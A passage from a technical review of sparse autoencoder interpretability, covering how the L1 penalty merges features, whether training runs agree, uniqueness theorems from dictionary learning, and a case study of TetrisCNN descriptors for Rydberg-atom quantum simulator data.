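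The penalty does not always replace tilted pairs with a single aligned atom. In GPT-2, with the L1 term at 0.3, the number of partly aligned atoms rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty did make these tilted atoms more consistent, with 72% of them now returning in other runs.

The ambiguous signal can also be removed without penalizing size. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that returned rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 0.8% to 33.9% across the models they tested, probably because the SAE no longer used latents on the dominant signal. For GPT-2, they got much of the gain in agreement without retraining, by leaving the first position of each text out of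 the importance ranking, which raised the share from 5.5% to 70%.

These repairs changed which latents ranked highest far more than they changed the dictionaries as a whole. With the direction removed, 44% to 68% of all latents returned, about the same as before, so some of the remaining disagreement must have other causes.

### Two features through one atom

When two true features at right angles both have value 1 on the same input, two separate atoms rebuild the input with an L1 penalty of 2. One atom of length 1 pointing halfway between the features rebuilds it with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty here is lower for an atom that matches neither feature.

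Delisle and Tan prove that when atoms have length 1 and activations are not negative, the sum of the activations is at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and equals it only if every active atom points along that vector. The penalty is therefore always lowest for an atom aligned with the input, whether the input contains one feature or the sum of several. This is why both aligning an atom with the dominant direction and merging two features reduce the penalty.

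Whether merging lowers the total penalty depends on the other inputs. Suppose one feature is "animal" and the other is "dog", which is active only when "animal" is. With one atom per feature, the penalty is 1 for an input with only "animal" and 2 for an input with both. If the second atom instead points halfway between the features, the penalties are 1 and 1.41, and the SAE still rebuilds every input perfectly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that the best dictionary for two such features has exactly this form. If "dog" could also occur alone, these two atoms could not rebuild it without a negative activation, so the SAE would need a third atom or would rebuild some inputs imperfectly.

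The penalty can favour a merged atom even for independent features if the dictionary has a spare atom. If two such features are each active on 1% of inputs, they coincide so rarely that a merged atom would reduce the average penalty by only about 0.3%. The reduction grows quickly as features occur together more often. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". In small experiments, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty recovered independent features correctly but merged nested ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that even without an L1 term, reconstruction error can favour mixing features when too few latents are allowed to be active.

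Merging may also explain the 1,300 tilted atoms in GPT-2. If a latent for an ordinary feature is often active where the dominant signal is large, tilting its atom towards that signal lets one activation represent both the feature and part of the signal, which would otherwise take two activations. Delisle and Tan do not test this explanation.

It can be hard to say which atoms would count as correct. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built inputs by combining one feature from each of two pairs. A small network stored each pair as opposite directions along one axis of a plane. When they trained SAEs on that plane with an L1 penalty, the atoms tended to lie along the diagonals, so each stood for a combination of two features.

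Several readers objected that these SAEs had not failed. In the first experiment, the two active features always had equal size A, so every data point lay on a diagonal. One reader calculated that the penalty would be 2A for features along the axes and 1.41A for features along the diagonals. Another pointed out that the data contained no evidence of the axes Anders and colleagues intended, and that a different set of features could have generated the same data. Anders accepted the criticism of this experiment.

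In the second experiment, the two sizes varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The objection is weaker here because the data do distinguish the true variables. If each size is uniform between 0 and 1, the data fill a square, and only coordinates parallel to its sides are statistically independent. A method that tests for independence could therefore find the original axes. But the average L1 penalty is 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, so minimizing it favors the diagonals.

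Anders and colleagues then changed the data so that 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same arithmetic, the penalty is now about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. More SAEs found the true features, but some still learned combinations, and in those cases training did not reach the solution with the lowest penalty.

Plascencia found a larger gap of this kind. He trained L1-penalized SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features, some of them nested, packed into 64 dimensions. None of the 200 runs recovered the full set, and none contained a merged atom by his definition. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but used 10 to 28 times as many activations as the true features would have needed. For each setting, all 20 seeds ended with nearly the same loss. Knowing which solution has the lowest loss is therefore not enough to predict what an SAE will learn.

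### What agreement between runs can show

Almost all of the top latents in GPT-2 reappeared across runs trained with an L1 penalty. These shared latents might be features that the model uses, or they might just be the way to reconstruct its activations with the smallest penalty. The penalty would make nearly all runs agree in either case, so their agreement is hardly evidence for one explanation over the other. It does show that the latents are not accidents of a particular seed.

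Two other results from Delisle and Tan show agreement between runs rising as dictionaries get worse. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised the strength of the L1 term from 0 to 10 and compared two seeds. The share of all latents that returned rose from 62.5% to 92.8%, but the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%, and only about eight latents remained active per input. On GPT-2, without an L1 term, they started every run with one atom already aligned with the dominant direction. The share of the top 50 that returned rose from 5.5% to 68%, partly because the runs shared this starting point, and the error outside that direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

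The problem is clearest with nested features such as "animal" and "dog". Every run that reached the lowest loss would contain the same merged atom for the two, and none would have an atom for "dog" alone, so the runs would agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

It also matters which network is trained under the rule. Theiss and colleagues show that a minimum-weight rule can single out one pattern of hidden activations, and if training a network really minimizes its weights, that pattern belongs to the network. In an SAE, the researcher applies the L1 penalty to a second network. The language model was trained without that penalty, so there is no reason to expect its own computation to keep the penalty low.

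Testing whether the model uses a latent requires intervening on it. Delisle and Tan changed the activations of five latents to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are" as if the subject of the sentence had changed. With latents from the original top 50, the model never switched, whether it was GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they first excluded the partly aligned atoms from the ranking, the models switched in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. They compared TopK dictionaries trained with and without the dominant direction, but not the ones trained with the added L1 term, so it is unknown whether the latents that the penalty made reproducible would pass the same test.

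## When a sparse solution is provably the only one

Different runs can agree on a solution without having found the true variables. A uniqueness theorem can rule this out by proving that no other sparse solution fits the data. But some of the theorem's assumptions may be about the true variables themselves, and nobody can check those assumptions on a language model's activations.

### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

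The problem is simplest when the dictionary is known and only the activations are missing. Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane. Atom d₁ points right, d₂ points up, and d₃ points diagonally between them. A code for a vector is a set of activations that rebuilds it from these atoms. The vector (2, 0) has only one code with a single active atom, 2d₁. But (2, 1) needs two atoms, and any two will do:

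(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + 1.41d₃ = 2.83d₃ − d₂

Even with perfect data and a known dictionary, one cannot tell which pair generated this vector.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a general rule based on the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If a code has fewer active atoms than half the spark, every other code for the same vector has more active atoms. To see why, suppose two different codes with at most k active atoms each rebuild the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a nonzero code for the zero vector with at most 2k active atoms. Those atoms are linearly dependent, so k is at least half the spark. In the plane the spark is 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active atom but not for two.

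This rule is hard to apply to an SAE, because finding the spark means searching through subsets of atoms. For example, the SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents per input. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096.

The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, is easier to compute. According to *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms. Guaranteeing uniqueness with 40 active atoms would require μ below 1/79, or about 0.013. No dictionary of this size can have a μ that low, because the Welch bound implies that some pair among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a similarity of at least 0.033. Even if μ were 0.033, the rule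 would guarantee uniqueness only up to 15 active atoms. For random atoms, μ is about 0.19 and the limit is three. Researchers can compute μ for any trained SAE, but a dictionary that fails this test may still have unique codes.

The restricted isometry property concerns whole groups of atoms instead of the worst pair. It requires that every code z with at most a given number of active atoms satisfy

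(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, ‖z‖ is the length of z, and δ is some number below 1. The rebuilt vector must therefore be about as long as the code. If this holds for up to 2k active atoms, two different codes with k active atoms each cannot rebuild the same vector. The property also limits the effect of noise, because two such codes that each rebuild an input to within ε are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. Random dictionaries can have the property for far more active atoms than the coherence rule covers, but verifying it for a particular dictionary again requires checking every combination.

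### When the L1 penalty keeps the wrong candidate

These rules cover which codes exist, but not which one the L1 penalty selects. For the vector (2, 1), the three codes have penalties of 3, 2.41 and 3.83, so minimising the penalty selects d₁ with d₃ even if d₁ and d₂ generated the data. This is the merging effect described earlier. The penalty can also select the wrong code when only one combination of candidates fits exactly.

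Suppose y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third candidate predictor, x₃, is not in this formula but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. The lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

If the lasso kept only x₁ and x₂, soft thresholding would reduce both coefficients to 2 − λ and leave λx₁ + λx₂ unexplained. The task gradient on x₃ would be its covariance with this remainder, 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. By the survival rule, x₃ stays off only if this gradient is at most λ, so x₃ switches on because 1.2λ exceeds λ.

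The lasso solution is unique at every λ, but it never consists of x₁ and x₂ alone. When λ is above 2.4, the lasso keeps none of the candidates. Between 1.4 and 2.4 it keeps only x₃, the one irrelevant candidate, and below 1.4 it keeps all three. Below 1.4 the coefficient of x₃ is 0.71λ, so with noise-free data a researcher could lower the penalty and see that coefficient shrink toward zero. Noise makes this harder, because a weak penalty also lets in other irrelevant candidates.

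Statisticians call the general requirement the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one predicts each irrelevant candidate from the relevant ones by linear regression and adds up the coefficients, after reversing the sign of any that belong to a candidate with a negative effect on y. The lasso reliably selects the right set only if this total lies between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant candidate. In the example, the total is 1.2. If x₂ had a negative effect on y, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would leave x₃ out.

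A researcher can measure the correlations among the candidates, but the condition also depends on which of them are relevant and on the signs of their effects. The researcher can still check the condition for each plausible answer and at least learn which ones the lasso would miss. The condition does not carry over directly to a scientific bottleneck, because the network after the bottleneck need not be linear. A nonlinear network could use the cube of the magnetization just as well as the magnetization itself.

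### Recovering an unknown dictionary

An SAE has to learn the atoms as well as the codes. Suppose each input combines two atoms. Inputs that combine A with B lie in one plane, and inputs that combine A with C lie in another. The two planes intersect along the direction of A, so the data determine that direction even if A never occurs alone. But if A occurs only with B, there is no second plane, and almost any other direction in the plane of A and B could replace A.

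Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the data contain no noise, that at most k atoms are active per input, and that different codes of this kind always produce different inputs. They also require k + 1 randomly drawn inputs for every possible combination of k atoms. Then, with probability one, any dictionary that reconstructs the data with at most k active atoms per input matches the true dictionary except for the order and scale of its atoms, regardless of which algorithm found it.

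With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, meeting the theorem's conditions would take more than 10⁹⁷ inputs, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. Fewer inputs may be enough, because the theorem only gives a sufficient number. The variety it requires is a more serious obstacle for language. "Dog" never occurs without "animal", for instance, so no amount of text would supply all the combinations.

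Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, needed far less data, but for a narrower problem. They assume n linearly independent atoms in n dimensions, no noise, and atoms that become active independently at random. A number of samples proportional to n log n is then enough to make every other solution less sparse than the true one. Because the dictionary is square, the activations in any other solution are weighted sums of the true ones. If two true atoms are each active on 1% of inputs, a mixture of their activations is non-zero on almost 2%, so mixing makes the solution less sparse.

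They also give an efficient algorithm that works when each input has at most about √n active atoms, or about 28 for n = 768, ignoring constants. But SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions, and researchers can't test whether the true atoms activate independently without already knowing them.

### Where the L1 penalty has its minimum

Both of these uniqueness results count active atoms. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) instead studies the dictionary that rebuilds the data exactly with the smallest L1 penalty. It also assumes a square dictionary and no noise, but it allows some inputs to have many active atoms. If the atoms overlap little enough, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum, so any small change to it raises the penalty. The number of samples needed is again roughly proportional to n log n. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization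 Dictionary Learning* (Wu, 2015) extends the result to inputs that average up to a constant times 1/μ² active atoms.

Training may not reach a local minimum unless it starts close enough, and another dictionary may have a lower penalty. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives an example with two perpendicular atoms. Each atom is active on 67% of inputs, and when both are active, their activations have nearly equal sizes. By direct calculation, the average penalty is about 10.7 for the true atoms and 10.6 for the same atoms rotated by 45°.

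Wang and colleagues found another way to recognise the true dictionary. Around a sharp minimum, the loss rises in proportion to the distance from it, as |x| does around zero, whereas x² is almost flat there. For square dictionaries, noiseless data and a broad class of random codes, they prove that only the true dictionary can be a sharp local minimum. Sometimes it isn't one, and then no sharp minimum exists. A researcher can test a learned dictionary for sharpness by perturbing it, but passing the test identifies the true atoms only if the data come from such a model.

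In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study the setting closest to an L1-trained SAE. Their loss combines squared reconstruction error with an L1 penalty, and they allow more atoms than dimensions, noise, and some inputs that do not fit the model at all. They prove that this loss very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary. Without noise, this minimum's distance from the true dictionary is at most proportional to λ, so a weaker penalty lowers the bound on the error.

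The theorem assumes that, for any atom and any k others, the absolute similarities between that atom and the others add up to no more than 1/4. In any dictionary the size of an SAE's, with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this total is at least about 1.3 for some atom and 40 others, so the theorem cannot apply to a true dictionary of this size. It also requires the number of samples to grow with the dimension times the cube of the number of atoms, which is about 50 trillion here, ignoring constants. Even if the minimum exists, training may not reach it, as Plascencia's experiments with L1-penalized SAEs suggest.

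### Theorems written for sparse autoencoders

Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution for an SAE without an L1 penalty is unique and correct in the limit where at most one feature is active per input. The SAE must have exactly as many latents as true features, and no two feature directions may have a positive cosine similarity. When one feature is active, every other latent then receives a sum of zero or less, which the ReLU turns into zero.

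Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how often they occur together, so these assumptions cannot be checked directly. Cui and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per token when they trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M. If each of those latents represented a true feature, the data would be far from the limit the theorem requires.

For such cases they propose weighting the reconstruction error separately in each dimension, with less weight where more features overlap. Since the overlap is unknown, they use the variance as a stand-in. The weighted loss brought SAEs closer to the known features in dense synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, it raised a language model's accuracy at predicting a latent's activations from a written description by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. That is evidence that the latents became easier to understand, but latents can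 become easier to understand without matching the real features more closely.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, do not assume that the number of features is known. They assume that activations are never negative, that each input has only a few active features, and that feature directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that features rarely occur together. If there are n features, the share of one feature's inputs on which any other feature is also active must be well below 1/√n. With 10,000 features, that means well below 1%. The features "dog" and "animal" would violate this assumption, because "animal" is active on every input where "dog" is.

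Under these conditions, they prove that the data have a smallest dictionary. Any other dictionary that meets the conditions and fits the data has nearly the same directions as the smallest one, or splits some of them into several atoms. For example, one dictionary might have a single atom for "dog" and another might have separate atoms for large and small dogs, and neither would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training procedure can find the features. The procedure keeps most latents off with a fixed negative constant in each one instead of a penalty. The proof assumes that feature directions are random and that latents do not affect one another during training. It also requires more than about n^1.5 latents for n features, which is a million latents for 10,000 features. In practice, they use a more elaborate version of the procedure. The guarantee does not extend to SAEs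 trained with an L1 penalty or TopK.

A researcher can measure how often learned latents are active together, but this may not show how often the underlying features are active together. Suppose an SAE has one atom for "animal" alone and another for "animal" and "dog" combined. The two latents are never active on the same input, so the co-occurrence test gives a perfect result. In this case the atoms' directions would reveal the problem, because their cosine similarity is 0.71 when it should be near 0.

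### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson and colleagues study a property that researchers can measure without knowing the true features. They call an SAE statistically identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. Structural identifiability is the stronger property of recovering the concepts that generated the data.

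Structural identifiability requires agreement between runs. If every run ended within 5° of the true atoms, matching atoms from any two runs would be at most 10° apart. Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between matching atoms from standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which corresponds to about 36°. When two matching atoms are that far apart, at least one is 18° or more from the true direction. One of the runs might still be right, but the training method cannot guarantee that any given run is.

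However, different runs can agree and still be wrong, because they can all converge on the same wrong atom, such as the merged one for "animal" and "dog". So Nelson and colleagues do not claim that SAEs meeting their conditions recover the true concepts.

### The same atoms with different codes

Runs can even agree on every atom and still assign different latents to an input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four atoms in one plane. Let d₁ point right and d₂ point up, and let d₃ and d₄ lie between them, in the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then

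(1, 1) = d₁ + d₂ ≈ 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄

With k = 2, one SAE could reconstruct this input perfectly using d₁ and d₂, and another could do so using d₃ and d₄. An L1 penalty would favour d₃ and d₄, whichever pair generated the data. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not how often real SAEs learn them.

To rule out these cases, Nelson and colleagues use a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. They pool the active atoms of any two inputs that actually occur and require the property only for such pooled sets. Combinations that never arise in the data don't matter. They then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes if both meet this condition and several others:

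- The reconstruction error is small on every input.
- For every latent, there are two inputs on which it is the only active latent they share.
- No two latents are always active together.
- Inputs with the same active latents have sufficiently varied activations.
- Each code is the best possible one for its set of active atoms.

The proof again uses the places where planes cross to identify single atoms, this time with some reconstruction error. After the paper was accepted, the team wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their assumption about varied activations was too weak. The theorem holds under the stronger assumption that the activations spread over a region with positive volume.

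These assumptions are about the trained SAEs and the data, so researchers can test most of them on real activations, at least on a sample. The error requirement is the hardest to meet. For inputs of length 1 and 40 active latents, the constants in the proof require an error below about 0.013 even in the most favourable case. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, so its typical error was about 0.38. The theorem therefore suggests what might make SAEs more stable but does not guarantee that these SAEs are stable.

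### The identifiable SAE and its gains

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard TopK SAE. First, they allowed negative activations and kept the 40 largest in absolute value. TopK dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, and one signed latent can replace both. Second, they added a loss term that pushes atoms with high activations on the same input towards being perpendicular, and called the result the identifiable SAE, or iSAE. Finally, they computed the code in five steps instead of one, which gave iSAE-ME.

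Each version was trained several times on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. In the table, "atoms" is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs. "Active" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Pythia: error | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: active | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
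| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The gain in stability on Pythia came from the signed activations. A value of 0.398 means that two runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents, and 0.631 means about 31. Adding the loss term reduced agreement on Pythia but increased it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error and the least agreement on both models, but on synthetic data it made the runs match almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the best solution is hard to reach when training on real activations.

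The loss term did make the dictionaries better suited to unique codes. The average squared deviation from perfect isometry on Pythia fell from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 for random directions. This is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst case. Nelson and colleagues also used the learned dictionaries to compute codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds atoms one at a time. With the loss term, the overlap between these codes rose from 0.398 to 0.472 on Pythia.

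Codes can also differ because the SAE's encoder is too simple. On synthetic data, signed TopK dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.935, but the overlap between their active latents was only 0.487. The slower algorithm raised the overlap to 0.914 with the same dictionaries, so in this case the dictionaries nearly determined the codes, but the SAE's encoder failed to find them.

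Signed latents may also be harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues rule out negative activations because the opposite of a feature's direction often represents a different or even contradictory concept. If so, a signed latent can combine two concepts even when it is stable.

The more stable SAEs did no better at isolating known concepts on Pythia. Simple classifiers using a few latents recognised chosen concepts with 90.9% accuracy for TopK, 90.6% for signed TopK and 90.7% for iSAE. In another test, Nelson and colleagues set latents to zero to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK scored 0.381, signed TopK 0.330 and iSAE 0.348 (higher is better). They note that this test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means a concept is absent only when activations cannot be negative.

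## Choosing spin correlators in quantum simulator data

No uniqueness theorem covers a bottleneck that feeds a nonlinear network, so physicists who use one have to test its descriptors by experiment. Cybiński and colleagues ran several such tests on TetrisCNN and concluded that the penalty had selected a particularly simple set of descriptors, and that other sets would have worked about as well. The tests also help to separate the influence of the data from that of the researchers' choices in setting up the network.

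### Two experiments with Rydberg atoms

A Rydberg atom is an atom in a highly excited state, which makes it interact strongly with its neighbours. Physicists can hold a grid of atoms in place with focused laser beams and use two states of each atom to represent the two directions of a spin. At the end of a run, they read every spin as +1 or −1 along a chosen axis, and the grid of readings is called a snapshot. Reading the spins destroys the quantum state, so each snapshot needs a new run.

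The Ising data come from *Programmable quantum simulation of 2D antiferromagnets with hundreds of Rydberg atoms* (Scholl, Schuler and colleagues, 2020). The array in these data has 8 × 8 atoms, and all spins start in the same direction along the Z axis. Lasers first mix the spins and then bring the array into an antiferromagnetic phase, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The snapshots show the spins along Z at 28 times between 0.6 and 6 microseconds.

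The XY data come from the 6 × 7 array in Chen, Bornet and colleagues' *Continuous Symmetry Breaking in a Two-dimensional Rydberg Array* (2022). The spins start in the chessboard pattern along Z. As the laser field that favours this pattern fades, the spins align with one another in the plane perpendicular to Z. Some runs end with a measurement along X and others along Z. TetrisCNN receives one snapshot of each kind as a pair. Both must come from the same moment in the experiment, but the pairing is otherwise arbitrary.

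The network learns to classify snapshots as before or after a transition, so someone first has to decide when the transition happens. Cybiński and colleagues compared five methods that need no labels. One of them, learning by confusion, trains a classifier for every possible dividing time and finds the one that is easiest to learn. Four methods placed the change in the Ising data at about 1.1 µs, while learning by confusion gave a less precise estimate of about 0.9 µs. All five agreed on 0.625 µs for the XY data. Two of the five used TetrisCNN as their network, so the labels were not fully independent of it, but the other three gave the same times without it.

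### What a branch can compute

Each bottleneck unit in TetrisCNN is the output of a branch, a small network whose only input is one pattern of neighbouring sites. The branch computes 32 weighted sums of the spins at those sites, applies a ReLU to each and combines the results into one number. It does this at every position where the pattern fits on the grid, and the unit's activation is the average over all positions.

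A spin correlator is the product of the spins in a pattern, averaged over all positions of that pattern. For a row of four spins with values +1, +1, −1 and +1, the one-spin correlator is the magnetization, 0.5. The three products of neighbouring spins are 1, −1 and −1, so the correlator for adjacent pairs is −1/3.

Every branch activation is an exact weighted sum of correlators, because a spin has only two possible values. A function of two spins s₁ and s₂ has four possible inputs, so four coefficients are enough to reproduce it:

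f(s₁, s₂) = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂

Higher powers are unnecessary because the square of a spin is always 1. For example,

ReLU(s₁ + s₂) = ½ + ½s₁ + ½s₂ + ½s₁s₂

Both sides equal 2 when both spins are +1, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over positions turns s₁ and s₂ into the magnetization and s₁s₂ into the correlator for adjacent pairs, apart from small differences at the edges of the grid. This branch would therefore output ½, plus the magnetization, plus half the pair correlator. The same argument works for any pattern, with one coefficient for each subset of its sites, and a linear regression recovers the coefficients after training. But the number of subsets grows quickly. A 3 × 3 square contains 400 different patterns and a 4 × 4 square contains 57,856.

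Physicists usually measure antiferromagnetic order by the staggered magnetization, the average spin on the black squares of the chessboard minus the average on the white ones. A branch cannot compute this difference because its averaging treats all positions alike. It can compute the correlator for adjacent pairs, which is close to −1 in a chessboard pattern.

The main experiments used the five patterns that fit in a 2 × 2 square: a single site, an adjacent pair, a diagonal pair, a corner of three sites and the full square. Each branch also averaged over rotations of its pattern. λ rose a hundredfold with each extra site, so it was 0.1 for both pairs and 10 for the corner. The rest of the network turned the five activations into a label.

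### One descriptor for Ising, three for XY

On the Ising data, only the single-site branch remained, and TetrisCNN labelled 99.14% of the validation snapshots correctly. This branch can compute only the magnetization M along Z, and the label changes at M = 0.387. In an array of 64 atoms, a snapshot is therefore labelled "before" if at most 19 atoms have left their starting state.

The accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because only three of the 28 measurement times lie before 1.1 µs. If each measurement time had the same number of snapshots, always predicting "after" would give 89% accuracy. The actual baseline may differ, because the number of snapshots varies by up to a factor of ten between measurement times.

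On the XY data three branches survived and the accuracy was 93.54%. The single-site branch computed mainly the magnetization along X. The two pair branches computed mainly the Z correlators for adjacent and diagonal pairs. In each case, one correlator explained at least 97% of the variance in the activation. Cybiński and colleagues then fitted a formula to the boundary between the two labels:

0.68X² + 0.21X + A − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0

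Here X is the magnetization along X, and A and D are the Z correlators for adjacent and diagonal pairs. In a perfect chessboard, A is −1 and D is 1, so with X = 0 the left side is −1.46 and the label is "before". When the pattern has vanished and all three quantities are zero, the left side is 0.35 and the label is "after". The formula reproduces 98.3% of the network's labels, and a version written in the branch activations reproduces 99.84%.

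The pairing of X and Z snapshots was arbitrary, so the researchers re-paired the snapshots at random ten times and trained a new network each time. All ten networks kept the same three branches, and the fitted boundary changed little.

| Term | Main fit | Mean and standard deviation over ten re-pairings |
|---|---|---|
| X² | 0.680 | 0.590 ± 0.092 |
| X | 0.206 | 0.278 ± 0.060 |
| A | 1 | 1 (fixed) |
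| D | −0.815 | −0.761 ± 0.060 |
| Constant | 0.346 | 0.347 ± 0.018 |

A formula for the boundary was more reliable than a formula for the network's whole output. *Speak so a physicist can understand you!* (Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues, 2024) presented the earlier version of the method, which fitted the whole output with symbolic regression, a search through combinations of arithmetic operations. The 2026 paper revisits this approach with a network that predicts the strength of the driving field in the Ising experiment. The best formula explained 92% of the variance in the network's output on validation snapshots, but it did worse than a constant guess on artificial snapshots of a disordered state. The boundary formula for the Ising classifier reproduced every label on the artificial snapshots.

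### Which change the networks detect

The Ising network detects the spins leaving their common starting direction around 1.1 µs, not the antiferromagnetic transition. Scholl and colleagues place the first 1.5 µs of the sweep in the paramagnetic phase and calculate that the transition occurs near 3.2 µs for a 6 × 6 array and 2.6 µs for a 10 × 10 array. Cybiński and colleagues were able to make this distinction because the bottleneck showed that the network relied on the magnetization.

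The later transition is detectable in the data. In *Wave function network description and Kolmogorov complexity of quantum many-body systems*, Mendes-Santos, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) linked each pair of snapshots from the same 8 × 8 experiment that differed in only a few spins. At early times the number of links per snapshot varied about as it would in a random network. From around 2.6 µs a few snapshots had very many links and most had few, a sign of strong correlations. Their estimate of the data's complexity rose until 2 µs and then fell steadily.

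The penalty selected descriptors for labels that changed at 1.1 µs, so it does not explain the missing transition. A network trained to separate snapshots from before and after 2.6 µs might keep the adjacent pair instead, because that pair's correlator also changes during the later transition.

The XY labels mark the intended transition, but the network detects it mostly from features other than the order parameter. Chen and colleagues measure the order as the average of X² over many snapshots minus the square of the average of X. The spins can align in any direction in the plane, so X is positive in some snapshots and negative in others. As the spins align, the average of X therefore stays near zero while the average of X² grows.

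A single snapshot gives only a rough estimate of that average. In an array of 42 unaligned spins, X typically lies within about 0.15 of zero. Alignment spreads the values more widely, but many still fall near zero, where they look the same as values from unaligned spins. When Cybiński and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of snapshots, those given only X snapshots reached 70.28% accuracy, those given only Z snapshots 91.19%, and those given both 93.07%. A formula with just the two Z correlators reproduces 96.53% of the labels the full XY network assigns. The X² term matters mainly near the transition, where it removes a disagreement of about 3%.

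The Z correlators track the fading of the initial chessboard, and Chen and colleagues warn that the loss of this pattern is not enough to diagnose the XY phase. When they switched the laser field off suddenly, the chessboard also disappeared, but the spins ended up in a hot, disordered state with almost no correlation along X. In such a state A, D and X are all near zero, so the fitted boundary would give a value near 0.35 and the label "after", as it does for the ordered state. The Z correlators resemble the smell in the outbreak example because they predict the labels well only as long as the loss of the chessboard and the new order occur together.

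### The squared magnetization

Cybiński and colleagues stress that the X² term is closely related to the known order parameter, but the 0.21X term weakens this match. The order parameter gives equal weight to snapshots with X = 0.5 and X = −0.5, whereas in the fitted boundary they contribute 0.275 and 0.065. With the average coefficients from the ten re-pairings, the contributions are 0.29 and 0.01, so the asymmetry does not come from one particular pairing.

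The networks trained on X snapshots alone are even more lopsided. Cybiński and colleagues give their boundary as

X² + 0.85X − 0.36 = 0

and describe it as consistent with the order parameter. The equation has two solutions, X = 0.31 and X = −1.16. A magnetization cannot be lower than −1, so only the first solution matters, and the rule amounts to asking whether X is above 0.31. A formula without any square could produce exactly the same labels.

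The asymmetry might come from the measurement. To read the spins along X, the experimenters first rotate them with a microwave pulse. According to Chen and colleagues, this works well only after about 0.5 µs, when the laser field that acts on half of the atoms has become weak enough. Before then, the pulse would leave many of those atoms in their common starting direction, giving early snapshots a net X magnetization unrelated to order. The labels change at 0.625 µs, soon after the readout becomes reliable.

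Chen and colleagues also found a small average X magnetization caused by measurement errors, and their order parameter subtracts it. TetrisCNN classifies one snapshot at a time, so it cannot make that correction. Cybiński and colleagues mention this error as something the network could exploit, but they do not establish whether it did.

### How much the ranking of patterns decides

To test the effect of the penalty, Cybiński and colleagues varied λ for the largest pattern while keeping it at 0.001 for a single site, and averaged the results over ten initializations. The same branches dominated at every setting where the largest λ exceeded about 0.1, one for Ising and three for XY. Accuracy hardly changed over the whole range. They interpreted this as the Rashomon effect, with the penalty selecting "a simple representative" from a large family of equivalent solutions.

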